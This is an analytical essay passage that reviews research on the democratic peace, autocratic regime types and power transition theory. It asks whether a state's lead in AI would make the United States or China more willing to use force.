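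In all four cases, what the state stood to lose by fighting seems to have mattered more than its reputation for peace or war. The United States attacked Spain once it had a new navy and invaded Iraq after the Soviet Union was gone, but it left the Soviet Union alone when the Soviet army could have taken Western Europe. Ming emperors marched into the steppe while they were winning. Relying on the past restraint of the United States or China is therefore risky if AI sharply reduces what they stand to lose by using force. However, the state did not have a decisive strategic advantage in any of the four cases.

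The most obvious omission is China since 1979. Its economy and armed forces have grown enormously relative to those of Vietnam, the Philippines and most of its other neighbors, yet it has fought fewer wars than it did when it was poor. It has increased its pressure at sea, and it is still weaker than the United States, so its behavior could change as that balance changes. For now, it belongs with the cases in which a state gained power and did not go to war more often. Adding it makes the score three out of five, and coin tosses would do at least that well half the time.

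## Whether democracies start fewer conflicts

The United States was a democracy in both 1898 and 1990, and both times it used force more often after it became stronger. Two episodes from one country can't show how democracies usually behave. Political scientists have used yearly data on thousands of pairs of states to test two claims that people often confuse.

Democracies rarely fight one another, a finding known as the dyadic democratic peace. The monadic democratic peace is the disputed claim that democracies are more peaceful towards all states. If only the dyadic claim is true, the United States may be peaceful towards Canada but treat Iraq as any other strong state would. China is not a democracy, so the dyadic finding gives no reason to expect American restraint towards it. The argument that a democracy would not abuse a decisive lead over an autocracy therefore depends on the monadic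 claim.

The dyadic finding gives people in other democracies, such as Japan or France, some reason to feel safer with a dominant United States than with an equally dominant autocracy.

### Peace between democracies

Dean Babst made the first systematic check of whether democracies fight each other in 1964, according to Democracy Action Lab's *The Influence of Democracy on International Peace* (2025), a Stanford review of the research. Babst examined 116 major wars from 1789 to 1941 and found none between two independent countries with elected governments. *Regime Types and International Conflict, 1816-1976* (Maoz and Abdolali, 1989) used data on militarized disputes and found that democracies rarely clashed with each other and never fought a war against each other. It also found that, on most measures, an individual state's type of government had no relation to how often it was in conflict.

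Critics reply that something else may cause both democracy and peace. Democracies tend to be rich, to trade with each other and to have the same allies. Imai and Lo (2021), in *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace*, calculated how strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain away the democratic peace. Their reasoning comes from a 1959 defense of the link between smoking and lung cancer. If smokers get the disease nine times as often as nonsmokers, and a gene is the real cause, the gene must be at least nine times as common among smokers. Imai and Lo found that a hidden cause would have to be 47 times more prevalent in pairs of democracies than in other pairs of states. By this standard the democratic peace is at least five times as robust as the link between smoking and cancer. In one set of tests on known rival explanations, only financial openness in the 1980s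 met the conditions for explaining it away.

This is strong evidence for the dyadic claim but no evidence for the monadic one, because it compares pairs of democracies with all other pairs. It also doesn't show how long the peace will last. Gowa's *Ballots and Bullets* found a democratic peace after the Second World War but not before the First. Most democracies were on the same side in the Cold War, so a shared enemy may have helped keep them at peace with each other.

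*Permanent Friends* (Gartzke and Weisiger, 2012) turned that idea into a general theory. They argue that democracies need each other against the autocracies when democracies are few and weak, but that their own differences matter more as they become stronger and the threat declines. According to a summary on Poliscidata, Allan Dafoe, John Oneal and Bruce Russett replied that Gartzke and Weisiger's tests contained data errors and did not directly address the question. If the theory is right, an American victory over China in AI would remove one of the reasons America's allies have been safe from the United States.

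### Democracies against everyone else

Quackenbush and Rudy (2006), in *Evaluating the Monadic Democratic Peace*, ran the most useful test for the argument about AI. They studied pairs of states that had an opportunity to fight between 1816 and 2001. They counted each pair as two cases per year, one with each state as the potential initiator, for a total of more than 330,000 cases. They estimated how likely the potential initiator was to start a dispute, controlling for distance, relative power, similarity of alliances and the time since the last dispute.

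| Potential initiator | Potential target | Likelihood of starting a dispute (two non-democracies = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Non-democracy | Non-democracy | 1.00 |
| Democracy | Non-democracy | 1.32 |
| Non-democracy | Democracy | 1.80 |
| Democracy | Democracy | 0.84 |

A democracy is about a third more likely than an autocracy to start a dispute with an autocracy. This contradicts the monadic claim that democracies are more peaceful toward all types of states, and Quackenbush and Rudy conclude that the claim has no empirical support.

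Their results are more favorable to democracies in another respect, which they don't discuss. When a democracy and an autocracy face each other, the autocracy is about 36 percent more likely to start a dispute (1.80/1.32). This is the closest these statistics come to supporting a preference for a democratic winner, but the difference is modest, and "dispute" includes threats and shows of force.

Power has a larger effect. In the same model, a state with nearly all of a pair's combined capabilities is about 2.1 times as likely to start a dispute as a state with almost none. A democracy paired with an autocracy would therefore be the more likely of the two to start a dispute if it held more than about 70 percent of their combined capabilities. The capabilities index covers military spending, soldiers, energy use, steel production and population, so it would not register a lead in AI. China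 has scored above the United States on this index since the 1990s.

The table also helps explain why researchers who study single states disagree. Let d be the share of potential targets that are democracies. A democracy's average likelihood of starting a dispute is then 0.84d + 1.32(1 − d), and an autocracy's is 1.80d + 1.00(1 − d). The two are equal when d is one quarter. Below that, democracies start more disputes overall than autocracies, and when d is one half, they start about 23 percent fewer. Democracies could look belligerent in the nineteenth century and peaceful in the late twentieth without changing how they treat either kind of state.

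#### Evidence for the monadic claim

Several studies find that democracies are more peaceful in general. *Assessing the Dyadic Nature of the Democratic Peace, 1918–88* (Rousseau, Gelpi and colleagues, 1996) studied single states instead of pairs and controlled for whether each state was satisfied with the status quo. Whether a state used violence first within a crisis depended mainly on the pair of states involved. But the study also found evidence that being a democracy, whatever the opponent, had a strong effect on whether crises arose at all. Quackenbush and Rudy describe the same study as finding a weak effect of having one democracy in a pair, which disappeared once the study controlled for satisfaction with the status quo. The two descriptions may refer to different stages of a conflict.

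Many twentieth-century democracies had won the world wars and liked the borders that resulted, so they had little reason to attack anyone. But a state can also accept the status quo only because changing it would be too difficult or dangerous. If AI made it easy to remove a hostile government, a democracy that had tolerated that government for decades might stop doing so.

Rousseau's *Democracy and War* later argued that democracies are less likely to initiate violence early in a dispute, whatever the opponent's type of government. Boehmer, in *A Re-assessment of Liberal Pacifism at the Monadic Level of Analysis*, also found that democracies started fewer militarized conflicts between 1884 and 1999. Quackenbush and Rudy have some basis for their skepticism, though. They point to an earlier study supporting the monadic claim. Its result disappeared when another researcher used a more suitable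 statistical model, and reversed when he used the standard measure of democracy.

The raw figures in *Political Competition and the Initiation of International Conflict* (Goldsmith, Semenovich and colleagues, 2017) also lean towards the monadic claim. The paper's averages and standard deviations for 1951 to 2006 can be used to calculate how many international crises each kind of state started per 10,000 yearly chances.

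| Kind of government | Polity score | Crises started per 10,000 chances |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 6 to 10 | 3.3 |
| Mixed, closer to democracy | 1 to 5 | 5.1 |
| Mixed, closer to autocracy | −5 to 0 | 2.9 |
| Autocracy | −10 to −6 | 5.3 |

The scores come from Polity, a project that rates governments from −10 to 10, mostly by how far institutions constrain the ruler. Democracies started nearly 40 percent fewer crises than autocracies did. About 37 percent of the potential targets were democracies, and on Quackenbush and Rudy's figures this alone would produce a gap of only about 12 percent. So the recent data may show a real monadic effect, meaning that democracies start fewer crises whatever kind of government they face. But the mixed governments closer to autocracy started the fewest crises of all, which doesn't fit well with the idea that more democracy brings more peace. These figures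 also don't adjust for power, distance or wealth.

#### Deaths in war

R. J. Rummel, the best-known defender of the monadic claim, argued that researchers should count deaths, because voters turn against a war as it becomes bloodier. Quackenbush and Rudy tested this with data on wars from 1816 to 1997. Their model predicts that a democracy loses an average of 5,985 soldiers in a war, compared with 22,302 for a non-democracy. But it also predicts that a democracy kills 52,325 enemy soldiers, compared with 11,016 for a non-democracy.

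Democracies seem good at fighting in ways that protect their own people, but that skill does not protect anyone else. The first difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, while the second passed it. The second matters more for a country on the losing side of an AI race.

### The interaction model and the American–Chinese pair

Most of these studies relied on the older dispute data, which Gibler and Miller consider full of errors. Williams used their replacement dataset in *The Democratic Peace* (2026), a chapter of his course text, *Death, Destruction, and Data*. His model covers 1816 to 2014 and estimates the chance that country 1 starts a confrontation with country 2:

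log-odds = β₀ + β₁D₁ + β₂D₂ + β₃(D₁ × D₂) + controls

D₁ and D₂ are the two countries' democracy scores, with 0 as the average. The controls are whether the countries are neighbors, the distance between them, whether either is a major power, and how long they have been at peace. The model includes an interaction term, D₁ × D₂, so the effect of one country's democracy depends on the other's. A one-unit increase in D₁ changes the log-odds by β₁ + β₃D₂.

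Suppose β₁ is −0.1 and β₃ is −0.2, which are invented values with the same signs as Williams's estimates. For a very democratic target, with a score of 2, the change is −0.5 and the odds of an attack fall by about 39 percent. For a very autocratic target, with a score of −2, the change is +0.3 and the odds rise by about 35 percent.

Williams found that more democratic states are less likely to start a confrontation with a democracy and more likely to start one with an autocracy. He also found that autocracies attack each other less than they attack democracies, which he calls a non-democratic peace. He offers several possible reasons, including flaws in the measure of democracy and common interests among similar governments. The United States scores far above average on democracy and China far below, so the model predicts that American democracy makes an American attack on China more likely.

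In *An interactive model of democratic peace*, Altman, Rojas-de-Galarreta and Urdinez (2021) found that two countries with unlike governments can still be peaceful if the average of their democracy scores is high. They used both the average and the gap between the two scores, which come from a 0-to-1 index compiled by V-Dem, a research institute in Sweden. A wide gap limits the average. Two countries 0.8 apart can't average more than 0.6, because one of them would have to score above 1. The peaceful mixed pairs are therefore ones like a full democracy and a flawed one, so the finding offers little reassurance about the United States and China. V-Dem has usually put the United States above 0.8 and China below 0.1, which makes their average a little under 0.5 and their gap close to the widest possible.

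None of this is a forecast for the United States and China. The estimates are averages over two centuries, for most of which no state had nuclear weapons, and they mainly concern disputes that stopped far short of war. Williams calls his own model "fairly bare-bones". Rasler and Thompson (2001), in *Rivalries and the Democratic Peace in the Major Power Subsystem*, studied only major powers and also found that mixed pairs have the most conflict, but whether two states were already rivals predicted conflict better than their types of government did. The United States and China would still be rivals if China became a democracy now.

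### Why democracies might hold back

A past pattern is a better guide to the future if its cause will still be present. The proposed causes of the democratic peace fall into a few groups, which lead to different predictions about how a democracy would treat China.

Some scholars emphasize norms, arguing that people who settle their own disputes by voting and bargaining may extend the habit to other countries that do the same. In John Owen's version, citizens trust states they see as liberal and suspect the others. The Democracy Action Lab review notes that he explained the Spanish–American War this way, arguing that at least one side either did not see the other as a liberal democracy or was not really one itself. Such norms restrain a democracy only towards governments it recognizes as like itself, and most Americans do not see the CCP that way.

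Others stress accountability to voters. Immanuel Kant argued in 1795 that citizens who would have to fight and pay for a war will hesitate to start one. James Fearon argued that accountability makes threats more credible. An elected leader who makes a public threat and then retreats looks weak and may lose office, so other governments have reason to take the threat seriously, and two democracies can settle a crisis before either misjudges the other. This mechanism makes threats clearer but no less common, and it would do little to stop a government that could safely carry out every threat it made.

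Goldsmith and colleagues focus on political competition, because a leader who faces a viable opposition has to expect criticism of any foreign policy mistake. They argue that attacking a democracy is hard to defend at home for three reasons: voters regard its government as legitimate, negotiation would probably have worked, and democracies are dangerous opponents in war. A leader can more easily present an attack on an autocracy as right, necessary and winnable. In their example, Peru never started a conflict with Ecuador when Peruvian politics was highly competitive and Ecuador was democratic, but did so three times after 1941 when competition was weaker. They also cite an experiment in which Chinese citizens were less willing to attack a democracy, though no opposition party in China can make use of that reluctance.

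#### Explanations that leave democracy out

Gartzke's "capitalist peace" theory attributes peace between democracies to economics. In advanced economies, he argues, wealth lies in mobile, intangible assets that an invader can't easily seize, and financial ties give governments ways to settle disputes without force. On this view, business ties protect China from the United States and Taiwan from China. Export controls and separate supply chains weaken that protection, whichever country imposes them. AI may weaken it further, because data centers and chip factories are valuable and can't be moved.

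Christopher Layne's explanation is realist, based on power and interest. He examined four crises in which democracies nearly fought each other. In the *Trent* affair of 1861, for example, an American warship took two Confederate envoys off a British mail ship, and Britain sent troops to Canada. Lincoln's government was already fighting a civil war and released the envoys. Layne found little sign in the records that either side held back because the other was a democracy. Four crises are a small sample, and he chose them because they were dangerous. But if he is right, a decisive strategic advantage would remove the main restraint on democracies, the other side's ability to hurt them.

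### If wars cost voters little

AI could reduce both the number of soldiers a country loses in a war and its leader's need for public consent. These changes could weaken Kant's explanation the most, because it holds that democracies avoid war when the citizens who would fight must consent to it. His explanation also has the weakest support. Gartzke and Weisiger point out that reluctance to shed one's own blood should make democracies more peaceful towards all countries, which most of the statistical evidence contradicts.

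The political scientist Jonathan Caverley argued in *Democratic Militarism* (2014) that voters become more willing to fight when money and machines replace soldiers, because the typical voter then bears little of the cost. Similarly, James Walsh and Marcus Schulzke found in survey experiments for the US Army War College in 2015 that Americans were more willing to support using force with drones than with ground troops.

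American presidents have already cited low risk to their forces as a reason to fight without Congress's approval. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president to end hostilities after 60 days unless Congress approves them. In 2011 the Obama administration kept bombing Libya past the deadline, arguing that the operation did not count as "hostilities" partly because American forces faced so little danger. In 2025 the Trump administration made much the same argument about its attacks on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. If that interpretation stands, a president who used robots instead of soldiers could keep fighting indefinitely without Congress's approval.

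Political competition would survive better, because an opposition can object to a war even when voters sacrifice nothing for it. But it would have fewer strong arguments. Of the three reasons for objecting that Goldsmith and colleagues give, the danger of losing would disappear, and the failure to negotiate would matter less to voters who had sacrificed nothing. That leaves legitimacy, which protects democracies far more than autocracies. An opposition also can't criticize an operation it doesn't know about, and cyberattacks and covert influence are easier to hide than an invasion. Many secret operations became public because a participant objected, but AI tools need very few operators, as Amodei points out, so fewer people could expose them.

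Of the restraints that keep democracies from starting wars, norms depend least on the lives and money a war would take. A public that thinks it wrong to attack a fellow democracy will probably still think so when the attack is easy. This norm is therefore the restraint most likely to last under advanced AI, but it protects China less than the other restraints do because China is not a democracy.

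### Party rule and personal rule in China

Jessica Weeks showed in *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012) that autocracies differ widely in how belligerent they are, which the comparisons so far hide by treating them as one group. She compared regimes by whether other members of the ruling group could punish or remove the leader, and whether those people were civilians or soldiers. Civilian regimes with powerful insiders, such as a ruling party whose senior members can replace its head, were no more belligerent overall than democracies. Military juntas were more belligerent, because the officers who can remove the leader tend to think force works. Personal dictators were also more belligerent, because nobody can reliably stop them and the kind of person who gains such a position is often unusually willing to use violence.

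Weeks's finding implies that whether the CCP can still restrain its leader matters more than the fact that China is an autocracy. From the 1980s to 2012 it mostly could, through term limits, customary retirement ages and a leadership that divided the main posts among its members.

Xi Jinping has dismantled much of this. In 2018 the legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency at his party's request. In 2022 he took a third term as party leader and filled the party's top committee with allies. By January 2026 he had removed or placed under investigation five of the six other members of the commission that commands the armed forces. By Weeks's criteria, China has moved a long way from party rule towards personal rule. Outsiders can't tell how far, because they can see insiders' power to remove a leader only when insiders use it. Observers of the Soviet Union, for example, did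 not expect Khrushchev's colleagues to depose him in 1964.

China's history roughly fits the theory. Four of its six inter-state wars on the Correlates of War Project's list took place under Mao, whom nobody could remove. But Deng, who governed with other party elders, invaded Vietnam, and Mao's China had more unsettled borders, which is another possible reason for its wars. Xi has fought no inter-state war in his 14 years in power. This is mildly reassuring at best, because even at Mao's rate of four wars in 27 years, a state would go 14 years without one about one time in eight.

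AI could also move a government from one of Weeks's types to another. Party elders and generals can restrain a leader because he needs them to govern and fight. If software and machines did their work, he would need them less, regardless of the party's written rules.

### Democratic erosion in the United States

If democratic institutions restrain the use of force, their condition when advanced AI arrives matters more than it did over the past century. Several indices record a decline in the United States. Freedom House, an American research organization, gave the country 94 points out of 100 in 2010 and 84 for 2024. Bright Line Watch, which surveys political scientists, found that their average rating of American democracy fell from 67 to 55 out of 100 between November 2024 and February 2025. Polity lowered its score to 5 at the end of 2020, when President Trump was contesting his election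 defeat, and raised it to 8 the next year. Quackenbush and Rudy would still have classified the United States as a democracy at 5, but Goldsmith and colleagues would have classified it as a mixed government.

The choice of index matters even more for the past. Williams compares three indices and finds that Polity gives the United States its top score for most of the country's history, while V-Dem puts it closer to autocracy than to democracy throughout the nineteenth century and into the twentieth. V-Dem takes into account who could vote, and in 1898 most women and, in practice, most Black southerners could not. By that measure the United States was not yet much of a democracy when it took the Philippines, so people who trust democracies could fairly discount the case. But they would then have fewer years of American democracy to draw conclusions from.

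Researchers disagree about how a partial loss of democracy affects a country's aggression. Baliga, Lucca and Sjöström sorted governments from 1816 to 2000 into dictatorships, limited democracies and full democracies, and found the limited democracies the most aggressive. The pattern held even in settled times, although earlier writers had blamed the turmoil of regime change. In their model, leaders of both kinds of democracy may lose power if they fail to stand up to a foreign threat, but attacking a country that is not hostile loses a leader the typical voter's support only in a full democracy. If a country slid from full to limited democracy, its leaders would still be under pressure to look tough but would no longer lose that support for unprovoked attacks.

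Altman and colleagues' approach leads to a different conclusion. Their earlier working paper, *An Interactive Model of the Democratic Peace* (2018), found that each step up in a pair's average democracy score lowered the odds of war by about 4 percent, and each step up in the gap between their scores raised them by 3 percent. The size of these effects suggests that a step is one point on a 100-point scale. On that assumption, a 20-point fall in the American score would lower the average with China by 10 points and narrow the gap by 20, reducing the odds of war with China by about 15 percent. The same fall would nearly triple the odds of war with a country that had previously matched the American score, though those odds were tiny to begin with. These estimates are too rough to rely on, but they illustrate that if peace between democracies depends on both sides staying democratic, the countries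 that had matched the American score would lose most from its fall.

In January 2025, President Trump refused to rule out using force to take Greenland, which belongs to Denmark. A year later, his administration again described military action as an option, before he said at Davos that he would not use force. Neither country fired a shot. The dyadic finding, that democracies rarely fight each other, would predict the absence of fighting but not the threat.

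General indices may also miss the legislature's control over war, which matters most here. That control had weakened long before any of these scores fell. Congress last declared war in 1942. Truman sent troops to Korea without a vote. Clinton kept bombing Serbia in 1999 after a resolution supporting the air war failed on a tied vote in the House. Trump did not ask for a vote before striking Iran's nuclear sites in 2025 or seizing Venezuela's president in 2026.

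## Whether rising powers and power transitions lead to war

Some scholars expect that a power transition, in which a rising state approaches or overtakes the leading one, will cause the two to clash whatever kind of government either has. If they are right, China's mostly peaceful record since 1979 and American democracy are both weak guides to the future, because relative power would matter more than past conduct or form of government.

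### Near-equality and dissatisfaction

In *World Politics* (1958), the political scientist A. F. K. Organski proposed power transition theory. He argued that the strongest state in the international hierarchy makes the rules of trade and diplomacy to suit itself and its friends, and that nobody can challenge it while it is far ahead. War becomes likely when a state that dislikes those rules grows almost as strong, usually because it has industrialized later and faster. Both conditions matter, because a state that likes the rules has little reason to fight over them and one that is far behind has little hope of winning. Many scholars of his time thought nearly the opposite, that a balance of power kept the peace because no state would lightly attack an equal.

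Organski and Jacek Kugler tested the theory in *The War Ledger* (1980). They measured power by national income, divided the years from 1860 to 1975 into periods of about twenty years, and compared pairs of the strongest states in each period.

| Power of the two states during the period | No war | War |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 4 | 0 |
| Roughly equal, neither overtakes | 6 | 0 |
| Roughly equal, one overtakes the other | 5 | 5 |

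If overtaking made no difference, all five cases that ended in war would be overtakings only about 1.6 percent of the time. But that calculation treats the twenty cases as independent. The study covered only four wars (the Franco-Prussian War, the Russo-Japanese War and the two world wars), so at least one of them must count as more than one case. In addition, half of the overtakings were peaceful.

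The table leaves out dissatisfaction, which is half of the theory. DiCicco, Chong and colleagues (2020) repeatedly raise this gap in *Roundtable XII-2*, a debate about a book by the political scientist Steve Chan. Researchers have tried to measure dissatisfaction by how closely a state's alliances resemble the leading state's, or by what it pays to borrow money, but no measure has won general acceptance. Chan points out that the theory concerns the combined effect of rising power and dissatisfaction. A statistical model would represent this by multiplying the two, as Williams's model does with two countries' democracy scores. A test that includes only power therefore does not test this theory.

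A state's satisfaction needs to be measured separately from whether it fought, because otherwise theorists can infer it from the outcome. The United States passed Britain in economic output in the 1870s, and the two never went to war over it. Power transition theorists explain that the Americans were content with the British order and only wanted a larger share of its benefits. This is plausible, but if the two had fought over Venezuela's border in 1896, they could have cited American complaints about British power as evidence of dissatisfaction.

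The theory is also unclear about who attacks and when. In 1958 Organski expected the challenger to attack before it caught up with the leader, but in 1980 he and Kugler found that it attacked afterwards. A 2000 book by Organski and several colleagues contains both answers within a few pages. Jack Levy, a reviewer in the debate, objects to the 1958 version because a challenger that attacks early will probably lose. He argues that it should wait, which gives the leader a motive for preventive war. Patrick Rhamey, another reviewer, replies that research has found that leaders attack less often than challengers that have already overtaken them.

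### Allison's sixteen cases

Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, made a simpler version famous as the Thucydides Trap in *Destined for War* (2017). The name comes from the Greek historian who wrote that the rise of Athens, and the fear this caused in Sparta, made war between them inevitable. The *Thucydides's Trap Case File*, compiled by Allison's team at Harvard's Belfer Center, lists sixteen rivalries over five hundred years in which a major rising power threatened to displace a major ruling power. Twelve ended in war. The four that did not are Spain and Portugal in the late fifteenth century, the United States and Britain in the early twentieth, the Soviet Union and the United States in the Cold War, and Germany against Britain and France since the 1990s.

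The team explained its method in the Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology*. It began with broad histories by writers such as Paul Kennedy and A. J. P. Taylor, noted each rivalry that they described as a contest between a rising and a ruling power, and checked it against specialist accounts. When historians differed, the team followed *The New Cambridge Modern History*. It used the Correlates of War Project's threshold for war, but only six of that project's 95 inter-state wars met the team's criteria. The team did not define "rise" and "rule" numerically, and it acknowledges that there is no agreed way to measure national power.

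Graduate students and faculty at New York University who set out to replicate the project raised the same problem with the definitions. The problem is visible in the project's list of cases, where the Soviet Union is one of the ruling powers that Germany challenged in 1939 and, two entries later, is the rising power. Some rivals were competing for world trade, while others wanted to dominate northern Europe or Korea.

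The team answers the charge of biased selection by saying that it looked for every case since 1500, not a sample. This answer would work only if someone could list every case. The team could find only rivalries that historians had thought worth describing as rivalries, and more historians study those that end in a great war than those that fade away.

#### Changing a few of the cases

The team could reasonably have decided several cases differently. Portugal and Castile fought from 1475 to 1479, but the team treats this as a war over who would inherit the Castilian throne and lists the rivalry as peaceful. The treaty that settled the rivalry dates from 1494, before the study's official starting point. The team counts Russia as a rising power before the Crimean War, although that war revealed how weak Russia was. It also counts Japan as a rising power in 1941, when the American economy was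 roughly five times as large as Japan's.

Allison's list omits some peaceful cases. Japan's economy gained on the United States' until about 1990, and many Americans expected it to take the lead. China overtook Russia as the largest economy in mainland Asia in the 1990s, and overtook Japan in 2010. Since the list includes a contest over northern Europe, it should include these cases too. Chan also names a missing war, the Opium War between Britain and China.

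| Coding | Wars | Cases | Share ending in war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allison's own | 12 | 16 | 75% |
| Count the war of 1475–79 | 13 | 16 | 81% |
| Drop Spain–Portugal and Germany since the 1990s | 12 | 14 | 86% |
| Drop Russia before Crimea and Japan in 1941 | 10 | 14 | 71% |
| Add the three peaceful Asian cases | 12 | 19 | 63% |
| Keep only contests that were at least partly global | 4 | 7 | 57% |
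| Keep only contests since 1945 | 0 | 2 | 0% |

Two or three changes move the rate of war by about ten percentage points in either direction. Counting only the cases that most resemble the present moves it further. Both rivalries since 1945 involved nuclear-armed states and neither ended in war, but two cases are far too few to establish a rate.

Even if every decision were correct, sixteen cases would be few. If they are treated as independent draws, they are consistent with any underlying rate of war from about 48 to 93 percent. As Hanania notes in *The "Thucydides Trap" Does Not Explain Geopolitics*, Allison lists the size of the dataset among seven objections in an appendix and does not pretend that it would satisfy a statistician. Allison says he is exploring a phenomenon, not proposing a law.

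A larger problem is that the list has no comparison group. Showing that power transitions make war more likely requires knowing how often great powers fought when neither was overtaking the other. European great powers fought one another in most decades of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. The list counts the Ottoman–Hapsburg rivalry as one case that ended in war, but the rivalry lasted more than 170 years, and few pairs of neighboring empires in that era stayed at peace for that long. Hanania (2021), in *Graham Allison and the Thucydides Trap Myth*, adds that the study omits other causes of war. He considers any one of its three flaws (unclear definitions, omitted causes and biased selection) enough to make it unusable for prediction.

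### Chan's objections and the replies

In *Thucydides's Trap?* (2020), Chan criticizes both Allison and the older theory, arguing that great powers have often fought when no power transition was under way and that some transitions have been peaceful. In 1941 Germany attacked the weaker Soviet Union and Japan attacked the stronger United States, so relative power can't have determined whether they went to war.

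In the reviews that DiCicco and colleagues collected, two of Kugler's former collaborators and successors, Tadeusz Kugler and Rhamey, fairly answer part of this. They say a few exceptions do not refute the theory because it only identifies the situation in which a great war is most likely. They also complain that Chan relies on old studies and ignores later work on how well governments can use their countries' resources. Rhamey writes that research has consistently confirmed the theory's central claim that war is more likely when states are nearly equal in power.

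Because there have been few great-power transitions, much of that later work studies many more pairs of states, including regional powers and small neighbors. Chan replies that Organski's theory was about the world's two strongest states and their struggle over the rules of the international system. Two South American neighbors of equal strength are not fighting over those rules, so I think he is right that evidence about such pairs only weakly supports a prediction about the United States and China.

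Chan also objects to assuming that the rising state wants to overturn the existing order. A rising state may be doing well under the current rules, and a dominant state in decline may break them. Yuan-kang Wang, who found in a study of Ming and Song strategy that Chinese rulers attacked when they were strong, replies that Allison never assumed the rising state starts the war. Sparta, the established power, started the war that gave the trap its name.

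The case file supports Wang on this. In at least three of the twelve wars, the ruling powers moved first. France got its allies to invade Hapsburg lands in 1521, Britain and France declared war on Russia in 1854, and France declared war on Prussia in 1870, though Bismarck had deliberately provoked it. The First World War may be a fourth. Allison's team presents it mainly as a German challenge to Britain, but Levy notes that Germany had largely given up its naval race with Britain by 1912 and was more afraid of Russia, whose army and railways were growing quickly. If Russia was the rising power, then Germany was the established one, and it attacked before its position got worse. The rate of war would stay the same under this reading, but the case would show the danger coming from the established power rather than the rising one.

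Levy accepts many of Chan's criticisms but thinks he doesn't clearly distinguish dissatisfaction from revisionism. A government can resent the existing order for decades and do nothing about it because it is too weak or has found a safer way to get what it wants. Rhamey likewise objects to inferring satisfaction from peaceful behavior, for example from the fact that China has not attacked Taiwan.

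Chan worries most that the idea of a Thucydides Trap could help bring about the war it predicts, if officials in Washington treat China as a certain enemy and Chinese officials respond in kind. Ayşe Zarakol, a historian of international relations, compares this to sixteenth-century Persia and India, where people believed that a conjunction of Jupiter and Saturn marked out a universal ruler. Kings who claimed the title gained real authority because everyone shared the belief. Wang thinks a widely known warning could equally make leaders careful. In 2014 Xi Jinping said that countries must work together to avoid the trap, and he reportedly raised it with President Trump in Beijing in May 2026, according to *Enough About the ‘Thucydides Trap’ Already*. These remarks don't show whether Chan or Wang is right, because a leader who brings up the trap might be urging caution or asking the other side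 to give way.

### Whether equality causes wars or wars cause equality

Lebow and Valentino (2009), in *Lost in transition*, doubt that the sequence of events described by power transition theory has happened often enough to matter. They find that no state has ever been able to arrange the international system to suit itself at the other major powers' expense for long, so challengers never faced the kind of dominant state that Organski described. Transitions have been very rare and mostly peaceful. Wars between rising and dominant states have also been rare, and neither side fought them mainly to defend or rewrite the international order.

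They also argue that power transitions have more often resulted from wars than caused them. The Soviet Union, for example, became the world's second most powerful state by defeating Germany in 1945. Levy's examples of transitions that Chan overlooked partly fit this pattern. France replaced Spain as the leading power in continental Europe by the end of the Thirty Years' War, in which the two fought each other for thirteen years.

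Lebow and Valentino find that power transitions seldom come from one economy simply growing faster than another. But China has gained on the United States this way, and people expect AI to shift power this way too, through faster research and production in one country. If Lebow and Valentino are right, history contains very few such transitions, so it gives little support to a forecast of either war or peace.

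Many studies had found that states of similar strength have more militarized disputes. Gibler (2017), in *State Development, Parity, and International Conflict*, challenges this evidence. Gibler noticed that the relative strength of most pairs of states hardly changes over time, and that states tend to be founded in regional groups. For instance, five small, poor Central American republics emerged from the breakup of one federation around 1840 without agreed borders. They were roughly equal in strength and had disputes with one another, but their equality need not have caused the disputes.

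Gibler tested this with several measures of the conditions under which states entered the international system. Each measure on its own removed any statistical link between equal power and the start of militarized disputes from 1816 to 2001. He also found no link between equal power and war in that period. He credits a colleague with pointing out that most wars are between unequal states or coalitions.

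A defender of power transition theory could reasonably reply that Gibler's result concerns states whose relative power stays the same, while the theory concerns the few cases in which it changes quickly. But the defender could then no longer use the large datasets Rhamey relies on. The 2011 study he cites for the claim that near-equality raises the risk of war predates Gibler's article. Without those datasets, the evidence is a handful of wars among great powers. Chan and Levy would also exclude the Franco-Prussian and Russo-Japanese wars, because none of the states involved was challenging Britain's position in the world, and only the two world wars would remain.

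If Gibler is right that unsettled borders produce the disputes, China's claims to Taiwan, the South China Sea and parts of the Indian frontier matter more to the risk of conflict than the size of its economy. This fits Johnston's finding that territory was the clearest cause of China's uses of force.

### Rising states and their weaker neighbors

Power transition theory is about war between the two strongest states, but most countries have more reason to worry about how a rising state will treat them. Allison's peaceful rivalries are less reassuring on that question, because three of the four rising states in them used force against weaker opponents. Spain conquered Granada in 1492 and then much of the Americas. The United States fought Spain and the Philippine independence movement. The Soviet Union invaded Hungary in 1956, Czechoslovakia in 1968 and Afghanistan in 1979. Reunified Germany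 is the exception, although it joined NATO's air war against Serbia in 1999.

Many of the rising states that did fight the ruling power had also fought other states first. Sweden defeated Russia and Poland before it invaded the Hapsburg empire, Prussia defeated Denmark before it fought France, and Japan invaded Manchuria ten years before it attacked Pearl Harbor. But these cases come from a list of notorious rivalries, which will contain many aggressive states, so they don't show how often rising states in general attack others. The closest available evidence is Quackenbush and Rudy's finding that stronger states are more likely to start disputes, but it measures the effect of being strong, not of growing stronger.

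Gill-Tiney (2023), *Rising Powers, Subordinate Monopolization, and Major Interstate War*, examines thirteen cases of rising powers between 1816 and 2010. It finds that a rising power is much more likely to fight another major power when it tries to close weaker states to its rivals, so that they need its consent to trade, invest or pursue their security there, than when it leaves those states open. Gill-Tiney reports more consistent support for this explanation than for those that emphasize the balance of power, status or domestic politics.

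Gill-Tiney opens with the example of Korea. In 1901 the former Japanese prime minister Itō Hirobumi told Russia's foreign minister that control of Korea was a matter of life and death for Japan. Japan offered to recognize Russian domination of Manchuria in return. The Russian minister would not accept Japanese bases on the Korean coast, which could have cut the sea route between Russia's two Pacific ports. Neither country threatened the other's heartland, thousands of miles away, but they were at war by 1904.

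If the pattern holds, a Chinese or American lead in AI would be most dangerous to the other country when it came with exclusive control over third countries. For example, a third country's government might be able to run its ministries and armed forces on one side's systems only if it shut out the other side.

### Beckley's states that have stopped rising quickly

Michael Beckley, a political scientist at Tufts University, argues in *The Peril of Peaking Powers* (2023) that the most dangerous states of the past 150 years were those whose long rise had begun to slow. He calls them peaking powers. He thinks power transition theorists worry about the wrong moment, since a state that is still growing fast has reason to be patient because it will be stronger later. Years of growth have given a peaking power a large military, high ambitions and worried rivals. When its growth slows for a long time,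 its leaders conclude that they have limited time to get what they want.

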